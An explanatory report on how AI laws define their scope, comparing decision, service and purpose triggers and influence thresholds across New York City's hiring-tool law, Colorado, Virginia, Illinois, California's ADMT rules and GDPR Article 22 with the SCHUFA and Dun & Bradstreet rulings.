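# What Brings an AI System under Regulation: Decision-Based and Service-Based Triggers

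## How a law decides which AI uses it covers

Each AI law covers only certain systems, uses and organisations, which it specifies in provisions often scattered over its definitions and exemptions. The condition that makes the law's duties apply is its scope trigger. Legislators have written many of these triggers. In the US states alone, they introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Some laws impose duties when software influences an important decision about a person, such as whether they get a job or a loan, and others when a company offers a certain kind of service, such as a public chatbot. Both kinds of trigger become hard to apply when suppliers build general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and were not made for one use, into ordinary office software.

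Suppose a manager has ten job applications in her inbox and asks her email program's built-in large language model assistant which looks strongest. It names one applicant and gives two reasons. She reads that application closely, skims the others and invites three people to interview. Her firm never bought a hiring tool. Whether her use of the assistant is regulated depends on the law, and within each law on a few separate parts of its scope clause.

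### The parts of a scope clause

*U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024), written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, analyzes the state bills of 2023 and 2024 in five parts: the definition of the technology, the areas of life covered, the software's role in the decision, the people who have duties under the law, and the exceptions. Most of those bills have since died, but the breakdown is still useful.

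**The technology.** Most state bills copy the definition of AI from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries: a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The email assistant easily meets this definition, as do many things that few people would call AI. A chapter in the handbook *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), published by the Aspen Institute's technology programme, objects that the OECD wording covers a traditional weather forecasting system. California's privacy agency avoided the word "AI" in its central term, automated decision-making technology (ADMT). Its definition, as Winters, Cavello and Richardson quote it in the handbook's entries on decision systems, starts from any technology that processes personal information and uses computation. Under either approach,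 the definition of the technology rarely settles a hard case. The handbook's closing chapter observes that coverage often depends mainly on companion terms such as "deployer" and "consequential decision".

A consequential decision is one about a person's access to something important, or about its terms. The usual list is education, employment, housing, lending, essential government services, health care, insurance and legal services. Hiring is nearly always included, so the manager's question falls within the usual list. California's AB 2930, a 2024 bill, also listed utilities, criminal justice, adoption and voting. Colorado's original AI act of 2024 covered decisions on both the "provision or denial" and the "cost or terms" of what it listed. The enrolled text of Virginia's HB 2094, the General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), covered only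 provision or denial. A landlord who used software to set one tenant's rent higher would therefore fit Colorado's wording but probably not Virginia's. Virginia's bill also listed access to employment but defined "consumer" to exclude anyone acting in an employment context, so it is doubtful whether the manager's ten applicants counted.

**The influence threshold** is how much the software's output must influence a decision before the law applies. Rice and colleagues found that legislators had the most trouble agreeing on this part, and the email case depends mostly on it.

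**Who owes the duties.** Most bills separate the developer, who makes or supplies the system, from the deployer, who uses it. Rice and colleagues support this split because developers choose a system's purpose and training data but usually cannot see how customers use it, while deployers see the use but know little about the design. The email case may involve at least two suppliers, one that trained the model and another that put it into the email program. An early draft of Virginia's bill had a separate category, "integrators", for companies that build another company's model into their own product. *AI Policy Defined*, an article from the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, gives the example of an HR-software company that embeds another company's résumé-scoring model. Legislators dropped the category before the bill reached the governor.

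Bills commonly exempt small businesses, organisations that other statutes already regulate, and some activities in the public interest. They also exempt commonplace technologies by name, such as calculators, spellcheckers, spreadsheets and spam filters. Some of these technology exemptions are conditional. California's rules exempt spreadsheets only if they do not replace human decision-making, while Virginia's bill exempted nineteen named technologies, including spreadsheets, without that condition. Virginia's exemption would have covered an employer that let a spreadsheet formula reject every applicant below a certain score, but California's would not.

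In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memo M-25-21 on federal agencies' own use of AI. The memo, archived by AGORA as *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), excludes from its definition of "AI system" common commercial products with embedded AI, "such as a word processor". The email program seems to fit this exclusion. The law firm Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025) supports that reading, summarizing the federal policies as covering software that agencies use primarily for its AI, not software that happens to include some. But the memo attaches its strictest duties to "high-impact AI", which it defines using the term "AI" rather than "AI system". It also applies its requirements to any functionality that relies on AI, separately from the larger system around it. A federal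 manager who relied on the email program's assistant to choose a new hire therefore could not be sure that the exclusion removed those duties.

### Decision, service and purpose triggers

A **decision trigger** applies a law to software based on its part in a decision about a person. Colorado's 2024 act is the standard example. In the text reproduced in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Report Supplement* (2024), it covers an AI system that, "when deployed", makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in making one. Legislators choose this design mainly to prevent discrimination in fields that civil rights law already covers. They are concerned with the harm done when someone loses a job or a flat, whatever program was involved, so they tie the duties to the decision. The drawback is that coverage then depends on what users do. The same email assistant can be outside the law when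 a manager asks it to shorten a memo and inside it when the manager relies on it to choose whom to hire.

A **service trigger** depends on what kind of service someone offers and to whom. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, SB 243, places duties on anyone who makes such a chatbot available to users in the state, whether or not it is used to make decisions about people. The concern is what the conversation itself may do to the user, so Curl and Rozenshtein list psychological harms separately from bias in automated decisions. A service trigger is also easier to apply in advance, because a company generally knows what it is offering, and the manager's question about applicants would not change whether the law applies.

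A law with a **purpose trigger** covers an AI system based on the use its supplier intends. The EU AI Act largely works this way, and it lists software intended for recruitment as high-risk. A purpose trigger lets legislators require the supplier, which is best placed to test and document a product, to do both before selling it. It works less well for products that have no specific intended use.

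A law can combine a decision trigger with a purpose trigger. Like Colorado's, Virginia's bill used the language of consequential decisions, but it covered only systems "specifically intended to" make such decisions autonomously or be a substantial factor in them. It would not have covered a general email assistant, even if a manager had blindly followed the assistant's advice on such a decision.

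### How much influence counts

The phrases that legislators and regulators have used for the influence threshold run roughly from narrowest to widest as follows.

- "Solely": Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on decisions that rest only on automated processing.
- "Replace or substantially replace": California's ADMT regulations, which the state finalised in September 2025.
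- "Principal basis": OMB's memo M-25-21 for federal agencies, and Virginia's HB 2094, which the governor vetoed.
- "Substantially assist or replace": New York City's Local Law 144, on hiring tools.
- "Materially influence": Massachusetts's HB 94, a bill.
- "Substantial factor": Colorado's 2024 act.
- "Assist", or "facilitate": the federal Algorithmic Accountability Act bill of 2019, which covered software that "facilitates human decision making".

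The order is only approximate, because each law defines its own words. Definitions of "principal basis", for example, can differ widely. Under the federal memo, AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety, with or without human oversight. An official can therefore review the output, sign the decision and still be using high-impact AI. The phrase was already in OMB's 2024 memo, as part of the definition of "rights-impacting" AI. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes how the 2025 version merged the "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into the single high-impact category.

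Virginia's bill used Colorado's broad phrase "substantial factor" but gave it a much narrower meaning by defining it through another term, "principal basis". A principal basis was an output that someone used to make a decision without human review or involvement, or without "meaningful consideration by a human". A quick and thoughtless human sign-off might have kept a system outside the bill, depending on how a court read that "or". No court will have to decide, because the governor vetoed the bill on March 24, 2025, and the House voted to sustain the veto on April 2, according to the bill tracker Plural Policy.

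The order of the terms is also unsettled at the wide end of the list. MultiState treats Massachusetts's "materially influence" as a lower bar than "substantial factor", which would swap their places. Colorado's own definition of "substantial factor" also includes "assists", since the factor must come from an AI system, assist in making the decision and be capable of altering its outcome. In the email case, an assistant that names one applicant out of ten could easily change who gets the interview. On the threshold alone, Colorado's 2024 wording therefore probably covers it, but California's probably does not, provided that the manager really weighs the applications herself.

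Rice and colleagues describe a dispute over this wording, based on their talks with state policymakers. Industry representatives say that a word like "facilitating" would cover calculators, Excel and scheduling tools. Civil rights groups say that a phrase like "controlling factor", which some bills used without defining it, lets a company avoid the law by having an employee rubber-stamp whatever the software produces. Both objections seem right. "Substantial factor" was the compromise, and neither side liked it.

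### Where the decision wording came from

Adams and colleagues trace nearly all legal definitions of AI to four sources: a 2018 US defence act, the OECD's recommendation, the EU AI Act's provisions on general-purpose AI, and the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill Congress has never passed. The wording about decisions in American bills comes largely from the Algorithmic Accountability Act.

Its sponsors introduced the first version in April 2019, after reports of discriminatory results from an Amazon algorithm and from Facebook's housing advertisements. They built on the GDPR and on New York City's attempt to make its agencies' algorithms more transparent. The bill defined an "automated decision system" as any computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" and affects consumers. Although "facilitates" is one of the broader verbs on the list, Winters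 argues in the handbook that the clause narrowed the bill considerably, because a company could avoid coverage by describing its process as less automated than it was.

The 2022 version replaced the phrase and covered any software or other computing process whose output "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". Cavello, who advised Senator Ron Wyden, a sponsor, on algorithmic accountability, explains in the handbook that the older phrase made software sound like a person. The bill excluded "passive computing infrastructure" such as web hosting and data storage. According to Cavello, it deliberately included spreadsheets, because a spreadsheet is a consequential technology when someone uses it to make a consequential decision. The bill limited its scope through a list of "critical decisions" and size thresholds for the companies it covered. Sponsors reintroduced it in June 2025.

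The states took the idea in two directions. The 2019 definition influenced Connecticut's SB 2 of 2024, according to Winters. That bill introduced the phrase "substantial factor", which Colorado's legislators adopted a few weeks later, along with a definition of AI derived from the OECD's. California's privacy agency moved through most of the list in a single rulemaking. It started with "facilitate human decisionmaking", changed this to "substantially facilitate" by July 2024, and ended with "replace or substantially replace" after industry groups complained that its definition was too broad and vague.

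None of the federal versions defined "decision". Cavello notes that a lawyer could argue over whether the word means a mental process or an outcome, and that the question becomes pressing with AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as give advice. If the manager tells her assistant to set up interviews with the three best applicants and it sends three invitations, the other seven lose their chance at the job, but it is not obvious that anyone decided against them.

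### Catching too much and too little

A scope clause can go wrong by covering too much or too little. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, calls a definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that don't need regulation given the law's objective, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that should be covered. Both depend on the law's aim. If the aim is to prevent discrimination in hiring, a law is over-inclusive if it covers an AI assistant that only sorts ten job applicants' emails by date. It is under-inclusive if it leaves out the assistant when an applicant gets the job because the manager read only the email it ranked first.

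Schuett adds that a definition should be precise enough to show clearly whether a case falls under it, understandable to people without expert knowledge, practicable (easy to apply with information that is normally available), and flexible enough to accommodate technical progress. He ties most of his requirements to existing legal principles. For example, over-inclusion conflicts with proportionality in EU law, and imprecision conflicts with legal certainty and the American doctrine that vague statutes are void.

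On these criteria he rejects "AI" as a scope term because it is over-inclusive and vague. He answers the objection that courts handle vague words all the time by saying that vagueness comes in degrees and that leaving the problem to judges only changes who has to solve it. He would define scope by technique, application and capability, preferably in combination. For example, a rule could cover facial recognition that uses supervised learning in law enforcement. One capability he includes, the ability to make decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, is close to a decision trigger. He compares an assistant that reminds its owner of friends' birthdays with one that can buy things. The distinction is sensible, but one general-purpose assistant can now do both, and rank job applicants too, so capability no longer separates the products.

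Schuett gives better scores to applications, the approach nearest to a list of covered domains. He rates them precise, understandable and practicable, and thinks they mostly avoid over-inclusion, but he doubts that they avoid under-inclusion and calls their flexibility debatable. He considers them practicable because he thinks information about a system's application is easy to obtain. This is true for a firm that buys a résumé-scoring product. The information is much harder to obtain for an email assistant, because a manager can use it to compare ten applicants without the vendor or the employer ever learning of it, and the applicants have no way of finding out.

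## New York City's hiring law: "substantially assist or replace"

New York City has enforced a decision trigger for hiring software since July 2023, and researchers and a state auditor have examined how its wording worked in practice. Under New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021), employers and employment agencies may use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion in the city only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use such a tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Fines reach $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

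In a bias audit, the auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool advanced for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each share by that of the most successful group. The result is the group's impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. New York's law sets no minimum ratio and does not require employers to do anything about a low one. But a low ratio on a public website could help someone who sues for discrimination, which gives employers a reason to prefer that the law not apply to them.

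### What makes a tool count

The statute covers any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that produces a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, if the employer uses that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined these words in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) after two rounds of public comment.

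The rule covers a tool only if a computer at least partly chooses the inputs, or how much each one counts, to make the tool's predictions or classifications more accurate. So a formula in which a personnel officer assigns two points for a degree and one for each year of experience is probably outside the law, even if it rejects applicants automatically. Covered outputs include rankings and recommendations about whom to interview, but not the output of software that only translates or transcribes, such as a program that turns a recorded interview into text.

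According to the agency's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law covers screening at any stage of hiring, even long before the final choice, but only for people who have applied for a specific position. So an employer can use software to search a résumé bank and decide whom to invite to apply without an audit or notice. This is a gap if the aim is to prevent discrimination, because people the software doesn't select may never hear about the job.

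The statute names some exclusions, including spreadsheets, calculators, databases and junk email filters, but they have little effect. They cover only tools that do not "automate, support, substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions and do not materially affect people. The main definition would not cover such tools anyway.

### The three situations

Most of the narrowing came from the rule's reading of "substantially assist or replace". An employer does this only if it uses the simplified output in one of these ways:

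- It relies solely on the output, with no other factors considered.
- It uses the output as one of a set of criteria and gives it more weight than any other criterion in the set.
- It uses the output to overrule conclusions derived from other factors, including human decision-making.

A score that makes up a third of an applicant's total substantially assists the decision in ordinary English, but it may not under the rule. In *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, the law firm Gibson Dunn interprets the definition as letting employers use a tool without a bias audit when their use falls outside the three situations.

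Suppose an employer ranks candidates by a weighted average of a software score, an interview score and an experience score. Anna gets 90 from the software and 60 on both other criteria, while Ben gets 50 from the software and 75 on both others. Without the software, Ben wins. If the software score counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, Anna wins by 72 to 65, and the law applies because the software score outweighs each of the other criteria. If the software score counts for 33%, the interview for 34% and experience for 33%, Anna still wins, by 69.9 to 66.8, but the law does not apply because the interview outweighs the software score.

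One can also calculate how often a score changes the order of two applicants. Assume that each criterion varies independently among applicants and follows the same bell curve. The share of pairs that the score puts in the opposite order from the one the other criteria would have given is arctan(w / √Σv²) / π, where w is the score's weight, the v's are the weights of the other criteria and the angle is in radians. For four ways of weighting a score, this gives:

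| Weight of the software's score | Weight of the other criteria | Does the law apply? | Pairs of applicants reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% and 30% | Yes | 24% |
| 33% | 34% and 33% | No | 19% |
| 20% | eight at 10% each | Yes | 20% |
| 49% | 51% | No | 24% |

Real criteria overlap, so the exact percentages would differ, but the pattern does not depend much on them. The rule's test is whether the score has the largest weight, which is a poor guide to how much the score changes the results. The rule covers the 20% score but not the 49% one, although the 49% score reverses more pairs. Colorado's later phrase, "materially influence", does not rank criteria this way, and California's test is based on human involvement instead of weights.

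The rule also does not define "criterion". The employer in the first row could merge the interview and experience into a single criterion called "background" with a weight of 60%. It would hire the same people, but the 40% score would no longer outweigh any other criterion.

The situation in which an output overrules other conclusions raises a different problem, because an employer must have the audit done and the notices out before it uses the tool. The employer may intend the score as a minor factor and learn only afterwards that a manager dropped the panel's favourite because of a low score, by which time it has already broken the law. If the score had confirmed the panel's choice, the same tool would have needed no audit.

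Many hiring decisions don't involve weighting criteria. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, told the agency in a comment on the rule's official page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in one fiscal year, or about 29 per position. If software ranks the applications and a recruiter reads from the top until she has enough good ones, she may believe she makes every decision herself. But the ranking is the only factor for the applicants she never reaches, so the rule arguably covers the process as sole reliance.

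The rule is harder to apply to the manager who asked her email assistant about ten applicants. A recommendation about whom to interview is one of the rule's own examples of a simplified output. She looked at all ten applications, so she did not rely solely on the assistant, but she may not know whether she gave its opinion more weight than anything else. If she did, her firm needed an audit of a general-purpose assistant's record in hiring. Nobody is likely to have collected the data for that, although the rule would accept test data instead. The firm also needed to notify the applicants ten business days before she asked.

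### What employers did

Five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues tried to find out how many employers were complying (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They randomly chose 391 employers from a list made up mostly of firms that had hired recent Cornell graduates, plus leading internship providers and employers already known to have published audits. Then 155 Cornell University students searched for audit reports and notices as if they were applying for jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking at its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, and the researchers checked their findings.

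Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 a notice. Among the 267 advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers had posted both documents in a form that complied with the law as the researchers understood it.

The lack of a posted audit at about 95% of the employers does not show that they broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such software, or may use it in a way that falls outside the three situations. It may have hidden the audit in an obscure part of the site, or never commissioned one. It may also have emailed its notices to people after they applied, which the students could not see because they did not submit applications. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell a breach from a lawful decision that the law does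 not apply. They could count the employers that complied, but could not tell how many others were required to.

The wording of the trigger contributes to this problem. Two employers can use the same vendor's model and have different duties because they describe its role in their process differently, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that description. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. This is weak evidence of how many employers used the wording to avoid the law, since few replied and some may have had no relevant software or no jobs in the city. Some of what employers posted is stronger evidence. One published a bias audit under a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool did not meet the legal definition. Others told applicants that they did not rely solely on such tools, but that does not exempt them,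 because sole reliance is only one of the three situations the law covers. Another employer told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but that, to comply with the law, it had stopped using them for New York jobs.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. But in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many, if not most, tools on the market fail that rule, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Selective publication would explain the difference, though the researchers could not prove it.

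Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, from July 2023 to early November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They contrast this with an industry report that more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software. The gap overstates the problem, since a program can track applications without scoring anybody. They also cite an earlier analysis of the public comments on the rule, in which Groves and colleagues found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition of the tools.

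Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that produces a simplified score or ranking from data about job seekers, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result, so that employers no longer decide whether the law applies to them. This seems clearly better than the present rule for products sold for screening, because an outsider could check coverage by looking at the product. It works less well for an email assistant, which produces a ranking only when someone asks for one. The law would then apply to the manager's question about ten applicants even if she ignored the answer, and outsiders would still not know that she had asked.

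### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Auditors interviewed officials, read the agency's procedures, made test calls to the city's 311 helpline and rechecked the agency's compliance reviews. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the agency. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

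The agency received only two complaints about these tools during the period, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. Misrouted complaints are one explanation, and the law's design is another. In its guidance, the agency asks complainants for the tool's name and type and any notice they received. An applicant whose employer has decided that the law doesn't apply gets no notice and usually doesn't know which tool, if any, rejected them.

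The 17 potential violations also don't cover employers that had decided the law did not apply to them. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had already published audits. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that offers such audits. The potential violations concerned matters such as the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence and how the results were posted. Even firms that accepted the law's duties therefore seem to have performed them badly, and the number of firms that wrongly rejected those duties remains unknown.

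The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is not very reassuring given how little anyone can observe. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, promising better handling of complaints, more technical help and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all of the potential violations in the audit. Wright and colleagues read the law as giving the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller concluded that it could act without complaints but seldom did.

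Enforcement may have become tougher in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's client alert from November, reports that the enforcing agency has more money and staff, a new research division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It advises companies to list their automated employment decision tools. In May a city council bill proposed an office to take complaints about AI through an online portal and recommend enforcement action. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. These measures could produce more investigations and better information, but an investigator would still have to establish how much weight an employer gave to a score.

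### Employment laws without an influence threshold

Illinois's HB 3773, in force since January 1, 2026, amends the state's Human Rights Act and, unlike New York City's law, contains no influence threshold. An employer violates the act if its use of AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal or other listed employment matters has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. The employer must also give notice that it uses AI for these purposes. The definition of AI resembles the OECD's and expressly includes generative AI, so it covers the manager's email assistant.

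The lack of a threshold in Illinois's law matters much less for the ban on discrimination than for the duty to give notice. A score with a weight of 5% may fall within the ban, but if it makes no difference to who gets hired, it will not have a discriminatory effect and the employer is not liable. The notice duty has no such limit. Read literally, it could require notice when a recruiter uses a chatbot to polish a job advertisement, and employees who receive notices about everything will learn little from them. Still, an Illinois employer cannot avoid the law by giving a score a weight of 33% instead of 34%.

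The lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* goes further, because it relies on laws that do not mention AI. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and got none of them. He sued Workday in the federal court for the Northern District of California under laws against race, age and disability discrimination. Workday replied that it was a software supplier, not his prospective employer.

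In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the main claims proceed. The statutes apply to an employer's agents as well as to the employer, and she found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was an agent, because its customers had handed over to its software the traditional job of rejecting some applicants and recommending others. He received one rejection at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read the application. In May 2025 the judge preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

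New York's law places no duty on vendors, and the agency's guidance confirms that a tool's maker is not responsible for its bias audit. Ordinary discrimination law could apply to Workday because coverage depends on who performed the hiring function, not on which techniques a tool uses or how much weight its output gets. But discrimination law requires no testing or notice in advance, and it depends on a rejected applicant having enough evidence to sue.

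Judge Lin also distinguished Workday from the supplier of a spreadsheet or email program, to whom an employer delegates no hiring function. That distinction was clear for older email programs, but it is harder to apply when the program includes an assistant that will pick the strongest of ten applicants on request. The employer may then have delegated part of the hiring without the supplier knowing. The supplier probably has a better defence than Workday, since it did not offer a screening service. Either way, the employer remains responsible for discrimination in its own hiring.

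## European and Californian rules that ask whether a human took part

New York's rule compares the weight of a software score with the weight of an employer's other criteria. The EU's data protection law and California's privacy regulations instead depend on whether a person took part in the decision. An employer usually knows whether anyone looked at an application, but that person may have looked for five seconds, or may agree with the software every time. Courts and regulators in both places have had to work out how much a reviewer must do before a decision counts as human.

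### "Based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruiting without any human intervention. Article 22 does not list covered domains or mention AI, so a simple formula can fall under it. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, state their view and contest the result. The organisation must also give people "meaningful information about the logic involved".

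These protections apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing a loan and an employee clicks "confirm", as she does for every refusal. On a literal reading of "solely", the protections do not cover this decision, because she took part in it. The bank would then owe the applicant neither a further review nor an explanation of the software's logic.

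The EU's national data protection authorities rejected this reading in joint guidelines that they revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The oversight must be meaningful, and the person who carries it out must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. "Meaningful" is now part of the usual definition, although the word does not appear in this part of Article 22. For example, *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes a decision taken "without meaningful human involvement".

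In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the idea to a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the judges found the review little more than symbolic. Rijo links an €825 million fine on Uber to automated decisions under Article 22, so a company that relies on token reviewers takes a financial risk.

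### The SCHUFA judgment

The guidelines deal with a weak reviewer inside one organisation, but in credit scoring one company calculates the score and another decides on the loan.

SCHUFA is Germany's main credit bureau. A bank refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it a poor score for her. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, so OQ sued the authority, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the EU's highest court.

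In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, which SCHUFA's software did without a person. The score also had a significant effect on the loan applicant, OQ, because the German court had found that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". It therefore did not matter whether someone at the bank had looked at her application.

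The judges also had a practical reason, which Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes. If the score were only a preparatory step and the bank's refusal the only decision, companies could get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them. The law firm TLT points out that SCHUFA would then have no duty to explain its scoring, and the bank would not have the information to explain it. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, notes that the court also held Article 22 to be a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person never invokes the right.

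For companies that supply scores, the judgment in effect lowered the influence threshold from "solely" to "draws strongly". A commentary on the legal site Mondaq raises the question of what "draws strongly" means in practice, and the judgment gives little guidance beyond "almost all cases". A bank that refuses 97 of every 100 applicants whose scores fall below its cut-off surely draws strongly on the score, but it is unclear whether one that refuses 60 does. Even a 97% refusal rate is imperfect evidence of influence, because people with poor scores often have debts and low incomes, and a careful loan officer who had never seen the score might have refused many of them anyway.

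The judgment also makes the supplier's duties depend on its customers' behaviour. SCHUFA can sell the same score to a bank that refuses everyone below a cut-off and to another that treats the score as background. The calculation is a decision in the first case and probably not in the second, though SCHUFA's software does the same thing in both. SCHUFA could ask its customers how they use its scores, or write limits into its contracts, but it can't see how a loan officer actually uses them.

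The ruling's reach is less clear when a single organisation both produces the score and acts on it. The broad reading of "decision" would fit a bank that calculates its own scores, but the worry about a gap in protection would not apply, because the bank has the information and can explain it. The bank could therefore argue that its case still depends on the older question of whether its employee's review was meaningful.

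The European rules would be hard to apply to the manager who asked her email assistant about ten applicants, if her firm were in Dublin. The assistant's recommendation is an automatic assessment of named people, like a score. But she asked only once, so there is no record of whether she almost always follows its recommendations. The email company also normally processes the messages on her firm's instructions, whereas SCHUFA scores people on its own account. The duties would most likely fall on her firm, and would depend on whether she really considered the nine applicants whom the assistant did not name.

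### What an applicant gets if Article 22 applies

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the same court explained what "meaningful information about the logic involved" requires. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found that the customer's finances were not good enough. The customer asked how the check had reached this result.

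The judges held that people in this position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. A complicated formula is not enough, because few people could understand it. A useful explanation might describe how much the result would have changed if the person's data had been different. If the company says part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests.

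This is a strong right, and a company can gain a lot by keeping a human involved enough in its decisions to avoid it. The right would also be difficult to satisfy with a large language model. The email assistant gave two reasons for its choice, but a model's stated reasons may not describe what produced its output. The firm could instead change one detail of an application, run the question again, and see whether the recommendation changes. That would give the applicant accurate information, but the firm would have to repeat the test many times because an assistant can give different answers to the same question.

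### The proposed rewrite of Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would rewrite Article 22. The article currently gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and the new wording would instead list the conditions under which an organisation may make them. The proposal would also allow a decision to qualify as necessary for a contract whether or not a human could have made it. At present, a company that relies on the contract exception can face the objection that automation was not necessary because an employee could have made the decision.

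The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would abandon a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text in which the member states' representatives appeared to have dropped the change to Article 22's structure. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, restores the "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions. However, its preamble still appears to allow a company to automate a decision that a human could also take. It adds that if several automated methods are equally effective, the company should choose the least intrusive one.

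The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Members of the European Parliament had presented a first draft report in July (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*). Parliament should settle its position in February, and the final negotiations can only start then (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

The Commission's proposal and the May draft both keep the words "based solely on automated processing". The dispute is over when organisations may automate a decision, so even if a reform on these lines were adopted, courts would still have to decide when a human reviewer's involvement is enough to take a decision outside those words.

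### California's "substantially replace"

California's privacy agency began with a threshold much wider than Article 22's and ended with one close to it. Its ADMT regulations, which apply from 1 January 2027, protect employees and job applicants as well as customers, but only against fairly large businesses. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a business is covered if it has annual revenue of roughly $28 million or more, has personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns more than half of its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

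A business that uses ADMT for a significant decision must tell people beforehand and, if they ask afterwards, explain how the technology reached its output and how the business used it. It must also either let them opt out or offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. An employer need not offer either if it uses the technology solely to assess how well applicants would do the job and the technology works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Significant decisions are those that provide or deny lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment or health care.

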